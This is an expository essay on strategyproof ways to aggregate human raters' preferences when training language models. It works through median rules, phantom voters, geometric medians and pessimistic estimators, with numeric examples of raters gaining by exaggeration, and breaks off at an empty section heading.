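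Two short arguments extend these cases. A rule that worked for more responses would give a rule for fewer, since the extra responses could be added at the bottom of every ballot in the same order. A rule that worked for a multiple of the number of raters would give a rule for the smaller group, since each ballot could be copied. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, confirmed the whole theorem. A version for human readers covers one of the two starting cases and takes more than 20 pages.

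The restriction to even numbers of raters may be necessary, because a computer search found rules that satisfy all three requirements for four responses and three or five raters. With three responses, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, is strategyproof if ties are broken suitably.

These odd cases don't include the usual ways of combining comparisons. Lederer also proves that with four or more responses and enough raters, a strategyproof rule cannot always return the majority ranking when one exists. This excludes the Copeland rule, which developers apply when they take a majority vote on each pair. One measure of how much a rater can gain by lying is the largest number of pairs on which she can make the output agree with her true preferences, divided by the number when she is honest. Under Borda, which results from pooling the labels,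 this ratio has no upper limit, because a rater whose honest count is zero can sometimes gain by lying. For ten responses, the worst-case ratio is between 35 and 45 under the Kemeny rule and 8 under a rule that orders responses by the worst rank any rater gives them.

The Kemeny distance gives a disagreement near the bottom of the ranking as much weight as one at the top. A rater who cares only about the trained model's outputs would mostly care about the top, and if only first place matters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

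### Ways out and their costs

The theorems assume that raters can have any preferences. If each rater has an ideal response length and likes responses less the further they are from it, taking the median of the reported ideals is strategyproof. This guarantee fails if some raters like very short and very long responses but dislike those in between.

Randomized rules can also rule out misreporting, but they are less decisive. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that picking a rater uniformly at random and choosing their favourite is the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that treats raters equally and always picks a unanimous favourite. If 99 out of 100 raters share a favourite and the other rater prefers something else, that rater's favourite is still chosen 1% of the time.

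Lederer proposes a rule that picks a response if, say, all but five raters rank it first, and otherwise picks a rater at random and uses her first choice. With that threshold, a rater who values her last choice at 0 is guaranteed to do best by reporting honestly only if she values her second choice at no more than a sixth of her first. The rule therefore suits raters with one strong favourite, but raters who would be nearly as happy with a compromise can manipulate it.

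Developers can also settle for approximate strategyproofness, which lets raters gain only slightly by misreporting. When each rater has her own favourite but all share a second choice, a rater who gets her favourite instead of the shared choice gains almost nothing, yet preventing that gain loses nearly all the welfare. Tolerating small gains makes sense in that case, but it is riskier when a lie that barely benefits one rater greatly harms the others.

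Checking a few reports can prevent, or nearly prevent, misreporting without payments. Fotakis and colleagues' rules verify selected raters and discard the reports of any who lied. With 1,000 possible responses, one such rule checks at most about 70 raters to come within 10% of the best welfare, however many raters there are, and leaves only a small incentive to lie. Another uses the same exponential formula as training with a KL penalty and a uniform starting model. Without checks, raters could gain by exaggerating under this rule, but verification makes it exactly strategyproof. However, the checker has to know whether a report is true, which is seldom possible when raters are reporting their values.

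Finally, a developer can charge each evaluator for the loss that its report causes the others. The developer can then maximise total reward exactly while each evaluator still does best by reporting honestly, provided that evaluators value outcomes in money and can pay. But a company that would pay a million dollars to have its products recommended then has far more influence than a volunteer who objects but could pay only a hundred.

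## Why does a median discourage exaggeration?

A developer who cannot charge raters or check their reports can still remove the incentive to misreport if each rater has an ideal target and likes other targets less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose five raters say how blunt an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true ideals are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the developer trains for the mean, the target is 5.4. The rater at 7 wants a blunter assistant than that, so she reports 10 and raises the mean to 6.0. If the developer trains for the median, the target is 5, and it stays at 5 when she reports 10.

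Given the other four reports, she can move the mean anywhere from 4 to 6. Within that range she prefers 6, but an honest report gets her only 5.4. She can move the median only between 4 and 5. A report in that range becomes the median, a lower one gives 4, and a higher one gives 5. An honest report already gets her 5, the value she prefers in that range.

This argument assumes that her preferences are single-peaked. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines this to mean that she has one ideal point $p$ and, whenever $y$ lies between $p$ and $z$, prefers $p$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$. Her preferences don't have to be symmetric, so the rater at 7 may prefer 4 to 8 if she dislikes rudeness more than vagueness.

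The proof for any odd number of raters follows the same steps. Fix everyone else's reports, honest or not, and let $a \le b$ be the two in the middle. If the remaining rater reports $x$, the median is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } x < a,\\ x & \text{if } a \le x \le b,\\ b & \text{if } x > b. \end{cases}$$

If her ideal $p$ is between $a$ and $b$, she gets exactly $p$ by reporting it honestly. If $p$ is above $b$, every target she can reach is below her ideal, and by reporting honestly she gets $b$, the closest one. Likewise, if $p$ is below $a$, she gets $a$. Reporting honestly is therefore always her best choice, so the median is strategyproof.

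With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports is not strategyproof. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two raters whose preferred values are 0 and 1. If both report honestly, the midpoint is 0.5, but the rater who prefers 0 can report −1 and move it to 0. Always using the lower of the two middle reports, or adding one fixed vote, restores strategyproofness.

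### Phantom voters

The lowest report, the highest report and any other fixed rank are strategyproof for the same reason as the median. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the rules that treat raters alike. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) states his theorem for rules that are also efficient, meaning that no other target would please one rater more without pleasing another less. Such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has the form

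$$f(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \mathrm{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

where the $\alpha$'s are fixed votes that the designer chooses in advance. Economists call them phantom voters. Without the efficiency requirement there are $n+1$ phantoms, which can outvote the raters. If the designer puts all of them at 3, the target is always 3.

So few numbers determine the whole rule because it is what Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call uncompromising. If a rater's ideal is above the target, that rater cannot change the target by giving a different report above it. Moving every report above the target to 10 and every report below it to 0 therefore gives the same result. The designer only has to choose a target for each $k$ from 0 to $n$, where $k$ raters report 10 and the rest report 0. These $n+1$ targets are the phantoms. Efficiency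 fixes the targets for $k=0$ and $k=n$, where the raters agree, and leaves $n-1$ to choose.

With the five ideals from before, the designer has four phantoms to place:

| Phantom votes | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | the plain median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 4 | the second-lowest report |
| 0, 3, 3, 10 | 4 | the median after two extra votes for 3 |
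| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | stays at 3 unless all raters are on one side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | an approximation to the mean |

Border and Jordan mention a real rule of this family, which the oil companies in the Iranian Consortium used from 1954 to set Iran's total output each year. Each company voted for a level, and they adopted the highest one that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. If the five raters had equal shares, this rule would require the support of four and give a target of 4. A developer could use a similar threshold to make an assistant blunter only when a large majority wants it.

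Phantoms also let a designer build in a prior, an expectation about raters' ideals formed before seeing their reports. The two extra votes for 3 in the table are a simple example. They count as much as two raters' reports, so they can shift the target for a panel of five but would barely affect a panel of 1,000.

Jennings and colleagues work out where the phantoms should go. If each rater's loss is the distance between the target and her ideal, the plain median minimises the total loss and a prior can't improve on it. If the loss is the squared distance, the mean minimises the total, but raters can manipulate it. A strategyproof rule can use the number of raters who want more than $x$, but not how much more they want. The designer has to estimate these distances from the prior. Let $G(x)$ be the share of raters above $x$ for which the expected mean would be exactly $x$:

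$$x = G(x)\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid p > x] + \big(1-G(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid p < x].$$

If $G$ rises steadily along the scale, the best strategyproof rule puts phantom number $k$ where $G(x) = k/n$. When ideals are equally likely anywhere on the scale, the phantoms are evenly spaced, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 for five raters. If the designer instead expects low ideals, with a probability density that falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 10, the phantoms move to about 1.4, 3.0, 4.8 and 6.9, and the target for the five raters drops from 5 to 4.8.

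Evenly spaced phantoms also give the same target as the mean would if every rater exaggerated as much as was useful to them. In the example, the raters at 2 and 4 would report 0, those at 7 and 9 would report 10, and the rater at 5 would report 5. The mean is then 5, and no rater can bring it closer to their true score by changing their report.

The developer must fix the phantoms before raters can influence them. If the developer centred them on the previous round's mean, a rater who expected to take part again could exaggerate in one round to shift the target in the next.

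### Several dimensions at once

Raters usually care about more than one quality. The simplest extension of the median is the coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, apply it to feature weights fitted to each rater's comparisons.

Suppose a rater misreports one or more of her coordinates. By the one-dimensional proof, each coordinate of the result either stays where it was or moves to a value she likes less. The honest result therefore lies in the box with her ideal at one corner and the result of the lie at the opposite corner. Honesty is best if she likes the far corner of every such box less than any other point in it. In *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti used this idea to extend single-peakedness to many dimensions. They proved that, under such preferences, every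 strategyproof rule that can produce every outcome is a generalised median.

Border and Jordan use a stricter condition called separability. In the simplest case, a rater's utility is a sum of single-peaked functions, one for each coordinate, so the length she prefers does not depend on how blunt the response is. They prove that a strategyproof rule that selects the raters' ideal whenever they all share one must choose each coordinate using only the raters' ideals for that coordinate.

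Without separability, the coordinate-wise median can reward lying. Suppose three raters choose levels of warmth and praise, and their ideals are (5, 5), (8, 3) and (8, 7). The coordinate-wise median is (8, 5). Suppose also that rater 1 finds too much warmth easier to bear when there is less praise. Her loss from warmth $w$ and praise $v$ is

$$(w-5)^2 + (v-5)^2 + 1.6\,(w-5)(v-5).$$

If she reports honestly, her loss is 9. She can't change the warmth, because the other two both want 8. But if she reports 3 for praise, the result becomes (8, 3) and her loss falls to 9 + 4 − 9.6 = 3.4. Without the −9.6 term, the same lie would raise her loss from 9 to 13.

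Border and Jordan prove that if raters may have any quadratic loss with even slight interactions of this kind, the only strategyproof rules that always choose an ideal shared by all raters are dictatorships. But this result concerns exact strategyproofness, and slight interactions may create only slight incentives to lie. If the coefficient in the example were 0.1 instead of 1.6, rater 1's best lie would reduce her loss by only 0.25%.

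A change of coordinates can also help if raters share the same interaction. Rater 1's loss has no interaction when written in terms of the sum and difference of warmth and praise. If all three raters had this loss around their own ideals, the developer could take the median sum, 11, and the median difference, 1, and train for warmth 6 and praise 5. This rule would be strategyproof. Border and Jordan point out that any single quadratic preference becomes separable in suitable coordinates, but different raters may need different coordinates.

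The coordinate-wise median can also give an infeasible result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe three voters who want to divide a budget as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so none of the budget is allocated. The same would happen if three departments each wanted all the weight on their own reward model. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, show that when the feasible outcomes do not form a box, generalised medians have to satisfy an additional condition to be strategyproof. Some strategyproof rules do work for budgets, and Jennings and colleagues cite one that maximises welfare when each voter's loss is the sum of the absolute differences from her ideal budget.

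### The geometric median

The geometric median avoids the empty budget by treating each report as a single point. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports:

$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert_2 .$$

If every rater pulls the result towards her report with the same force, however far away it is, the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. For the three budgets it gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Under the mean, a rater's pull grows with distance, so a single rater can move the result anywhere if the scale has no limits.

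Since only the direction of a pull matters, a rater who moves her report directly away from the geometric median changes nothing, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) observes. She can still gain by pulling in a different direction, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues show with three raters in two dimensions. Rater 1 is so far to the right that her pull always points right. Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so rater 2's pull also has a fixed direction, and the result must lie on a fixed line through rater 2's report. Rater 3 can slide the result along this line by changing her report. She does best by moving it to the point closest to her ideal, where a perpendicular from her ideal meets the line. If she is honest, her pull meets the line at 60 degrees instead, and the result is $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$ times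 as far from her ideal.

In less favourable cases the ratio can be arbitrarily large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues construct such cases by placing the other reports almost on a line, as happens when people disagree strongly about one quality and hardly at all about the rest. A small pull then moves the result much further along the divisive quality than along the others. A rater who cares about several qualities can gain by directing more of her pull towards the divisive one. If everyone does this, the reports cluster even closer to that line, which strengthens the incentive to do it again.

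These large gains require a rater's ideal to be in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also study a more typical case. They assume a large number of voters, whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The limit on what one voter can gain then depends on how quickly the slope of the total distance changes as the result moves away from the geometric median in different directions. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the fastest change to the slowest. With high probability, honesty leaves a voter at most about

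$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}$$

times as far from her ideal as her best lie would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this expression for two dimensions and give looser bounds for more, but Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, extends it to any number. If $\Lambda = 1$, she gains nothing by lying. The limit is 1.25 for $\Lambda = 4$ and about 5 for $\Lambda = 100$.

A developer could reduce the gain from exaggerating by rescaling the space so that pulls along divisive qualities count for less. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the right rescaling removes the incentive to exaggerate for a given kind of voter when there are many voters, but they leave open whether one always exists and how to compute it. The coordinate-wise median therefore has the better guarantee when raters' preferences are roughly separable and every combination of qualities is feasible.

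### Strength of feeling

None of these medians accounts for how strongly raters feel, which can make the result worse for the group. Suppose raters score a habit, such as opening every answer with a joke, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), and the developer adopts it if the combined score is above zero. If 60% of raters give a score of +0.1 and 40% give −1, the median is +0.1 and the developer adopts the habit. The mean is −0.34, so a developer using the mean would reject it. If the scores measure utility, using the median leads the developer to adopt a habit that makes raters worse off on average.

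The mean does better here only if enough raters are honest, and the 60% have a reason to exaggerate. If they all report +1, the mean becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the developer adopts the jokes anyway. The other 40% can't offset this because they are already at the other end of the scale. Extending the scale would only let both sides report more extreme scores.

When both sides exaggerate fully, the mean picks the same option as a majority vote. When only one side exaggerates, the mean can do worse than the median. Suppose raters score a model's habit from −1 to +1, and the developer keeps the habit if the combined score is positive. If 60% of raters value the habit at +0.5 and 40% at −0.5, the mean of their honest scores is +0.1, so the habit benefits raters on average. If the minority reports −1 while the majority stays honest, the mean falls to −0.1 and the developer drops the habit. The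 median stays at +0.5, so a developer using it would keep the habit.

A developer can't easily detect this kind of exaggeration. Collecting comparisons instead of scores doesn't help, because a rater can make a mild preference look strong by labelling consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore make their voting rule strategyproof by using only the direction of each rater's preference on each question, so exaggerating its strength has no effect.

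Even honest scores are hard to average, because the numbers on a scale may not be evenly spaced. Squaring the ideals 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 moves the median from 5 to 25, which is still the square of 5, but moves the mean from 5.4 to 35, which is the square of about 5.9. Jennings and colleagues show that, on a continuous scale, the only strategyproof rules that treat raters alike, respond to reports and are unaffected by such stretching are those that pick the score at a fixed rank, such as the median.

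The median ignores how strongly raters feel, which makes less sense when most of them are honest. In the joke example, about 63% of the mild majority would have to report +1 before the mean rose above zero. If fewer than that would exaggerate, the mean stays negative because 40% of raters strongly object, while the median is positive despite their objections.

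## Does the median still work on reward models fitted to comparisons?

The median rules above use each rater's exact preferences. A developer who collects comparisons can only estimate those preferences, and estimation errors can let a rater benefit from a lie that would otherwise be useless. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates) for this situation. The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that each of $k$ raters labels $n$ comparisons, and that the developer knows who gave which label.

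### From labels to a policy

The method has four steps.

1. For each rater $i$, the developer finds the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make her labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. This is the usual way to fit a reward model, but with a separate fit for each rater.
2. Around each estimate the developer draws a confidence ellipsoid,

$$C_i = \big\{\theta : \lVert \hat\theta_i - \theta \rVert_{\Sigma_i} \le f\big\}, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

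Here $\Sigma_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over her comparisons, and $x$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The ellipsoid is long in directions where her comparisons hardly varied. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rater's ellipsoid contains the weights she used to label.
3. The developer picks one point from each ellipsoid and takes the coordinate-wise median of the $k$ points. The medians obtainable this way form a set $\mathscr{C}$.
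4. The developer scores each policy by its average reward under the least favourable weights in $\mathscr{C}$, and trains the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. A policy gets no credit for a feature if the labels leave it unclear whether the median rater likes that feature.

### A majority vote on every feature

If every rater labels enough comparisons, the ellipsoids shrink to points, and the developer trains for the median $\mu$ of the reported weights. Write $z_\pi$ for the average features of policy $\pi$'s responses, so that its average reward is $\langle \mu, z_\pi \rangle$. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable vectors $z_\pi$ fill a hyperrectangle, a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. For example, if each feature can range from −1 to 1 independently of the others, the developer can make the model as polite as possible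 at any level of brevity.

The best policy then sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median is positive exactly when most raters report a positive weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater's utility is a sum over features, and lying in a majority vote between two options never gets her a better result on a feature, so the method is exactly strategyproof when the estimates are exact.

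It can still produce a bad model, as in this case with three honest raters:

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on politeness | Utility with both at −1 | Utility with both at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Rater 3 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median or total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

Both medians are negative, so the developer trains the model to be as long-winded and rude as possible, even though two of the three raters would have preferred the exact opposite. The box assumption removes the raters' incentive to lie, but good welfare requires a further assumption about how their weights are distributed.

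The box assumption is also why the proof of the $1/k$ ceiling on strategyproof rules doesn't apply to this method. In that proof, each response has its own feature, so a policy's average features are the probabilities of the responses and must add up to 1. They can't fill a box, because then a policy could give every response with probability 1 at once.

When the achievable averages don't form a box, a rater can gain by lying even if the developer uses the median of exact weights. Suppose the averages lie on the slanted line between the earlier responses $a$, with brevity and politeness of (1/2, 1/2), and $b$, with (3/4, 0). Three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median is (0.5, 0.4), which scores $a$ at 0.45 and $b$ at 0.375, so the developer trains for $a$. If rater 1 hides her liking for politeness and reports (1, 0), the median becomes (0.5, 0), which scores $a$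 at 0.25 and $b$ at 0.375. The developer then trains for $b$, and rater 1's true utility rises from 0.7 to 0.75.

Real training problems will rarely give a box. For a model that chooses between two responses to each of a finite number of queries, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the shape is a zonotope, which is the sum of one line segment per query. It is a box along the feature axes only if the two responses to every query differ in a single feature. If the politer response is usually also the longer one, the segments are slanted. A change of coordinates can align the segments with the axes when they have no more distinct directions than there are features, but a deployed model answers far more kinds of query than that.

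### Why a rater may still exaggerate

Suppose the achievable averages do form a box, but each rater labels only 100 comparisons. Suppose also that politeness is the only feature and that the two responses always differ by 1 in politeness. A rater with a true weight of 0.2 picks the politer response about 55 times. Her estimated weight is then 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the developer can't be sure that she likes politeness at all.

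Suppose two other raters have estimated weights of 1 and −1, also give or take 0.4. The median is −0.2 if we take the lower end of every interval and 0.6 if we take the upper end. Making the model either polite or rude could therefore be a mistake, so the pessimistic choice is an average politeness of 0. The first rater does better by labelling as if her weight were 1, picking the politer response 73 times instead of 55. The possible medians then run from 0.6 to 1.4, so the developer trains for full politeness and she gains 0.2.

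Rater $i$ exaggerates to keep the developer from misestimating her weights, not because of doubt about the other raters' weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that honesty would still be her best choice if the developer knew her weights exactly and had to estimate only everyone else's.

The same reasoning limits what she can gain. If her interval contains her true weight, the developer can doubt her vote only when that weight is within one interval's width of zero, and in that case she doesn't care much about the feature. With 10,000 comparisons the interval shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.24, and exaggerating gets her nothing. For $d$ features, Kleine Buening and colleagues give the bound

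$$\text{gain}_i \le c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \lVert z_\pi \rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the other raters report.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well rater $i$'s comparisons cover the policies that training could produce. If the responses she compares differ by only 0.1 in politeness, while the trained model's politeness can change by 1, her labels contain much less information about that change, and $\kappa_i$ is about ten times larger. She cannot influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the responses she sees, not on her labels. The developer can reduce it by choosing pairs that differ more.

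Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good coverage of only the best policy, because a pessimistic learner avoids policies it knows little about. Here the maximum runs over all policies because the guarantee has to hold for any reports by the other raters, and those reports could lead to almost any policy. Suppose a rater's comparisons hardly ever differ in humour, because nobody expected humour to matter. If the other raters split evenly on it, her vote decides, but the developer can barely tell which way she leans. She can gain a lot by labelling those few comparisons as emphatically as possible.

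Kleine Buening and colleagues note that for truthful reporting to be an equilibrium, the comparisons only have to cover the policy that honest reports would produce.

Exaggeration of this kind may not do much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a rater never benefits from reversing the sign of a weight, and that exaggerating a weight with the correct sign can't worsen the welfare guarantee, since it only protects her vote from estimation error. In the example, the three raters' total utility rises from 0 to 0.2 when the first rater exaggerates. But if the rater at −1 had a weight of −2, the same exaggeration would still succeed and the total would fall from 0 to −0.8. Exaggerating moves the result towards the majority vote that exact estimates would have given, which helps only where the majority vote is good for welfare.

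### How much data the welfare guarantee needs

If all raters are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gap in average utility between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained one by

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \lVert z_{\pi^*}\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The left-hand term comes from using a median when welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. The right-hand term comes from estimating the weights. It requires coverage of only the best policy, but it is multiplied by the number of raters.

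To estimate the orders of magnitude, we can use the 15 features and 2,387 annotators from Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis of preferences over language model responses. We assume that weight vectors and average feature vectors have length at most 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than the best. We also set $\delta$ to 0.05 and the constants and coverage factors to 1.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Limit on gain from lying | Loss from using a median | Loss from estimation |
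|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 48 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.048 | 1.07 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| 2,387 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1,212 |
| 2,387 | 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.26 | 121 |
| 2,387 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 12 |

A limit above 2 is uninformative, so the welfare guarantee is meaningful only in the third row. The limit on gains from lying is much more useful, and falls to about 0.05 with 10,000 comparisons per rater. With 2,387 raters, each would have to label about 2.2 billion comparisons for the estimation loss to fall to 0.26.

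These numbers are probably too optimistic, because the constants contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. When a rater nearly always picks the same response, her labels reveal little about how large the reward gap is. If $B$ is the greatest length of a weight vector and $L$ that of a feature vector, the limit on gains and the estimation loss are both multiplied by

$$2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}.$$

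This factor is about 5 for $LB = 1$ and 22 for $LB = 3$. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to tasks with $H$ steps, in which raters compare whole sequences of actions. The exponent then becomes $HLB$, so with ten steps and $LB = 1$, the factor is about 22,000.

The extra factor of $k$, though, looks like a product of the proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the raters' true weights with estimates one rater at a time, allow each replacement to move the median by that rater's full error, and add up all $k$ movements. The median can't move that far, because if every number in a list changes by at most 0.1, the median also changes by at most 0.1, however long the list is. The bound also gets worse with each added rater even when all raters have identical preferences, which is odd because each one brings $n$ more labels.

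When each rater's comparisons cover all the features equally well, the argument about lists applies to each feature separately, which replaces the factor $k$ with $\sqrt d$. For 15 features, this reduces the factor from 2,387 to about 4, and the estimation loss with 10,000 comparisons per rater from 121 to about 0.2. The smaller loss is far more encouraging, although 10,000 comparisons is still a lot of labelling for one person. In the worst case, any method has a loss of at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

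The proof does not account for correlated features. Suppose longer responses in the comparisons are nearly always more detailed too. The labels then determine the sum of a rater's weights on length and detail quite well, but not how that sum is split between them. If the estimate puts too much weight on length, it puts too little on detail, and the errors cancel for any policy that increases both. A coordinate-wise median can take its length weight from one rater and its detail weight from another, so the errors may no longer cancel and the loss can exceed the stated bound.

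### When the median misses the mean

The term that comes from using a median shrinks with more raters only if the median of their weights approaches the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that it does for raters drawn independently from any distribution without heavy tails. In their proof, they assume that well under half of raters have a weight exceeding the mean by more than a small amount, but in a skewed population more than half can.

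Suppose 70% of people mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% like it a lot, with a weight of 0.9. The mean is 0.2, so the model should have the feature. But the majority votes against it in about 92% of panels of 11 raters, and in practically every panel of 101. Adding raters makes the wrong decision more likely, and the average loss stays at 0.4. The earlier joke example goes wrong in the same way.

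Symmetry around the mean rules out these cases. Statisticians who use a median to estimate a mean generally assume this symmetry. Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues (2023) recommend the median as a robust choice for symmetric distributions, and Louati (2025), in *Performance of the empirical median for location estimation in heteroscedastic settings*, derives error bounds for symmetric variables that share a centre but differ in spread.

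Even symmetry isn't quite enough, because some raters also need weights near the middle for the median to settle there. If half the population has a weight of −0.2 and the other half 0.6, the weights are symmetric around 0.2, but either half is equally likely to be the majority in a random panel, however large the panel is.

The mean and median of a distribution are never more than one standard deviation apart, so the damage on a feature is small if raters nearly agree about it. The damage can be large where a minority feels strongly, which is also where a developer would most want to account for intensity.

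### Drift penalties and non-linear rewards

The evidence for the method is theoretical. The March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains no experiments, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version doesn't mention any. The two versions have the same main results, though the later abstract makes clearer that the $k$-fold loss of strategyproof methods is a worst case. The preprint defines the pessimistic score but doesn't explain how to compute it, which may be hard when the minimum runs over medians of thousands of ellipsoids.

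The method also leaves out the drift penalty that most developers use. Adding one brings back the incentive to exaggerate, even when the developer knows every reported weight exactly. Suppose three raters put weights of −1, 0.2 and 1 on politeness, and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, whose politeness is 1 and −1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training on the honest median of 0.2 makes the model polite 69% of the time. If the middle rater reports 1 instead, the median becomes 1, the model is polite 98% of the time, and her utility rises from 0.08 to 0.19. She gains because a larger median weight moves the model further under a penalty, and she wants it to move as far as possible. In this example, a developer could remove the incentive by training on only the sign of the median, with a fixed strength.

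Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards, restricted sets of policies and other models of how raters choose to future work. Later papers have mostly taken other approaches. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from known weights. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* studies raters who report repeatedly, and uses a weighted aggregate that should approach the best achievable performance over time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* still lists robust aggregation of strategic feedback as an open problem.

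Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a linear model can represent non-linear tastes if the developer adds features. For instance, a rater who likes medium-length responses can put a positive weight on length and a negative weight on its square. This works only for tastes that the chosen features can express. If training changes the model's internal representation, a guarantee that assumes fixed features holds only approximately.

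For the median method, extra features also break the box assumption, because a model can't have both a high average length and a low average squared length. For example, if length runs from 0 to 1 and three raters put weights of (1, −1), (2, −1) and (2, −4) on length and its square, their ideal lengths are 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The median weights are (2, −1), so the developer trains for a length of 1, the longest possible. If the first rater instead reports (1, −2), the median becomes (2, −2) and the model writes responses of length 0.5, her ideal. If the developer had asked the raters for their ideal lengths and taken the median, the first rater would have got 0.5 by telling the truth.

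## What do voting query by query and drawing one rater at random achieve?

The median method needs its box assumption because raters in effect vote on features, and a model often can't change one feature without changing another. Wojtowicz and colleagues let raters vote on answers instead. A model can give the briefer answer to one query and the politer answer to another, so the vote on one query doesn't restrict the vote on the next.

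They assume that the developer knows how often each kind of query will occur after deployment. For each query $z$, the model chooses between two responses, and $\alpha_z$ is the first response's features minus the second's. A rater with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\langle \theta_n, \alpha_z \rangle$ when the model gives the first response instead of the second, which is negative if she prefers the second.

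### The impact of a model

Suppose the model gives the first response to query $z$ with probability $p_z$. Compared with a model that tosses a coin for every query, rater $n$'s utility is

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\langle \theta_n, \alpha_z\rangle\big] = \langle \theta_n, \psi\rangle, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

Her weights are the same for every query, so they factor out of the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues call $\psi$ the model's impact. Its entry for each feature measures how much more of that feature the model delivers than coin tosses would.

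For example, suppose two kinds of query are equally common. In the first kind, the first response is briefer by 1. In the second kind, it is briefer by 1 but also less polite by 1. Suppose a model always gives the first response to the first kind of query and gives it a quarter of the time to the second kind. Its impact on brevity and politeness is (0.125, 0.125), so a rater with weights (1, 2) gets 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375.

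Two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently. Every rater values a lottery over several models the same as a single model with the average impact of those models. A model's weights have no such simple relation to welfare. For example, if a model already gives a response 99% of the time, doubling its weights changes almost nothing.

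The achievable impacts form the zonotope described in the previous section. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact strictly inside it corresponds to exactly one set of model weights, ignoring directions in which the two responses to a query never differ. Impacts on the boundary require the model to choose some answers with certainty, so it can approach them as its weights grow but never reach them.

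### What every strategyproof rule has in common

The argument for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem used a rater's menu, the set of outcomes she can still bring about once the others have reported. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule for choosing an impact is strategyproof exactly when each rater's menu depends only on the other raters' reports and the rule always chooses her favourite impact from that menu.

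If a rater can't change her menu, lying can only get her another impact from it, and an honest report already gets her favourite. Conversely, for any strategyproof rule, we can define her menu as everything she could obtain by some report. An honest report must then lead to her favourite, because otherwise she could gain by submitting the report that does.

This description makes a rule easy to check but hard to invent, because the single impact the developer deploys must be every rater's favourite on her own menu. Nobody has found an explicit list of all the rules that meet this condition, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study a family of rules that they can prove meet it.

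### Voting by issues

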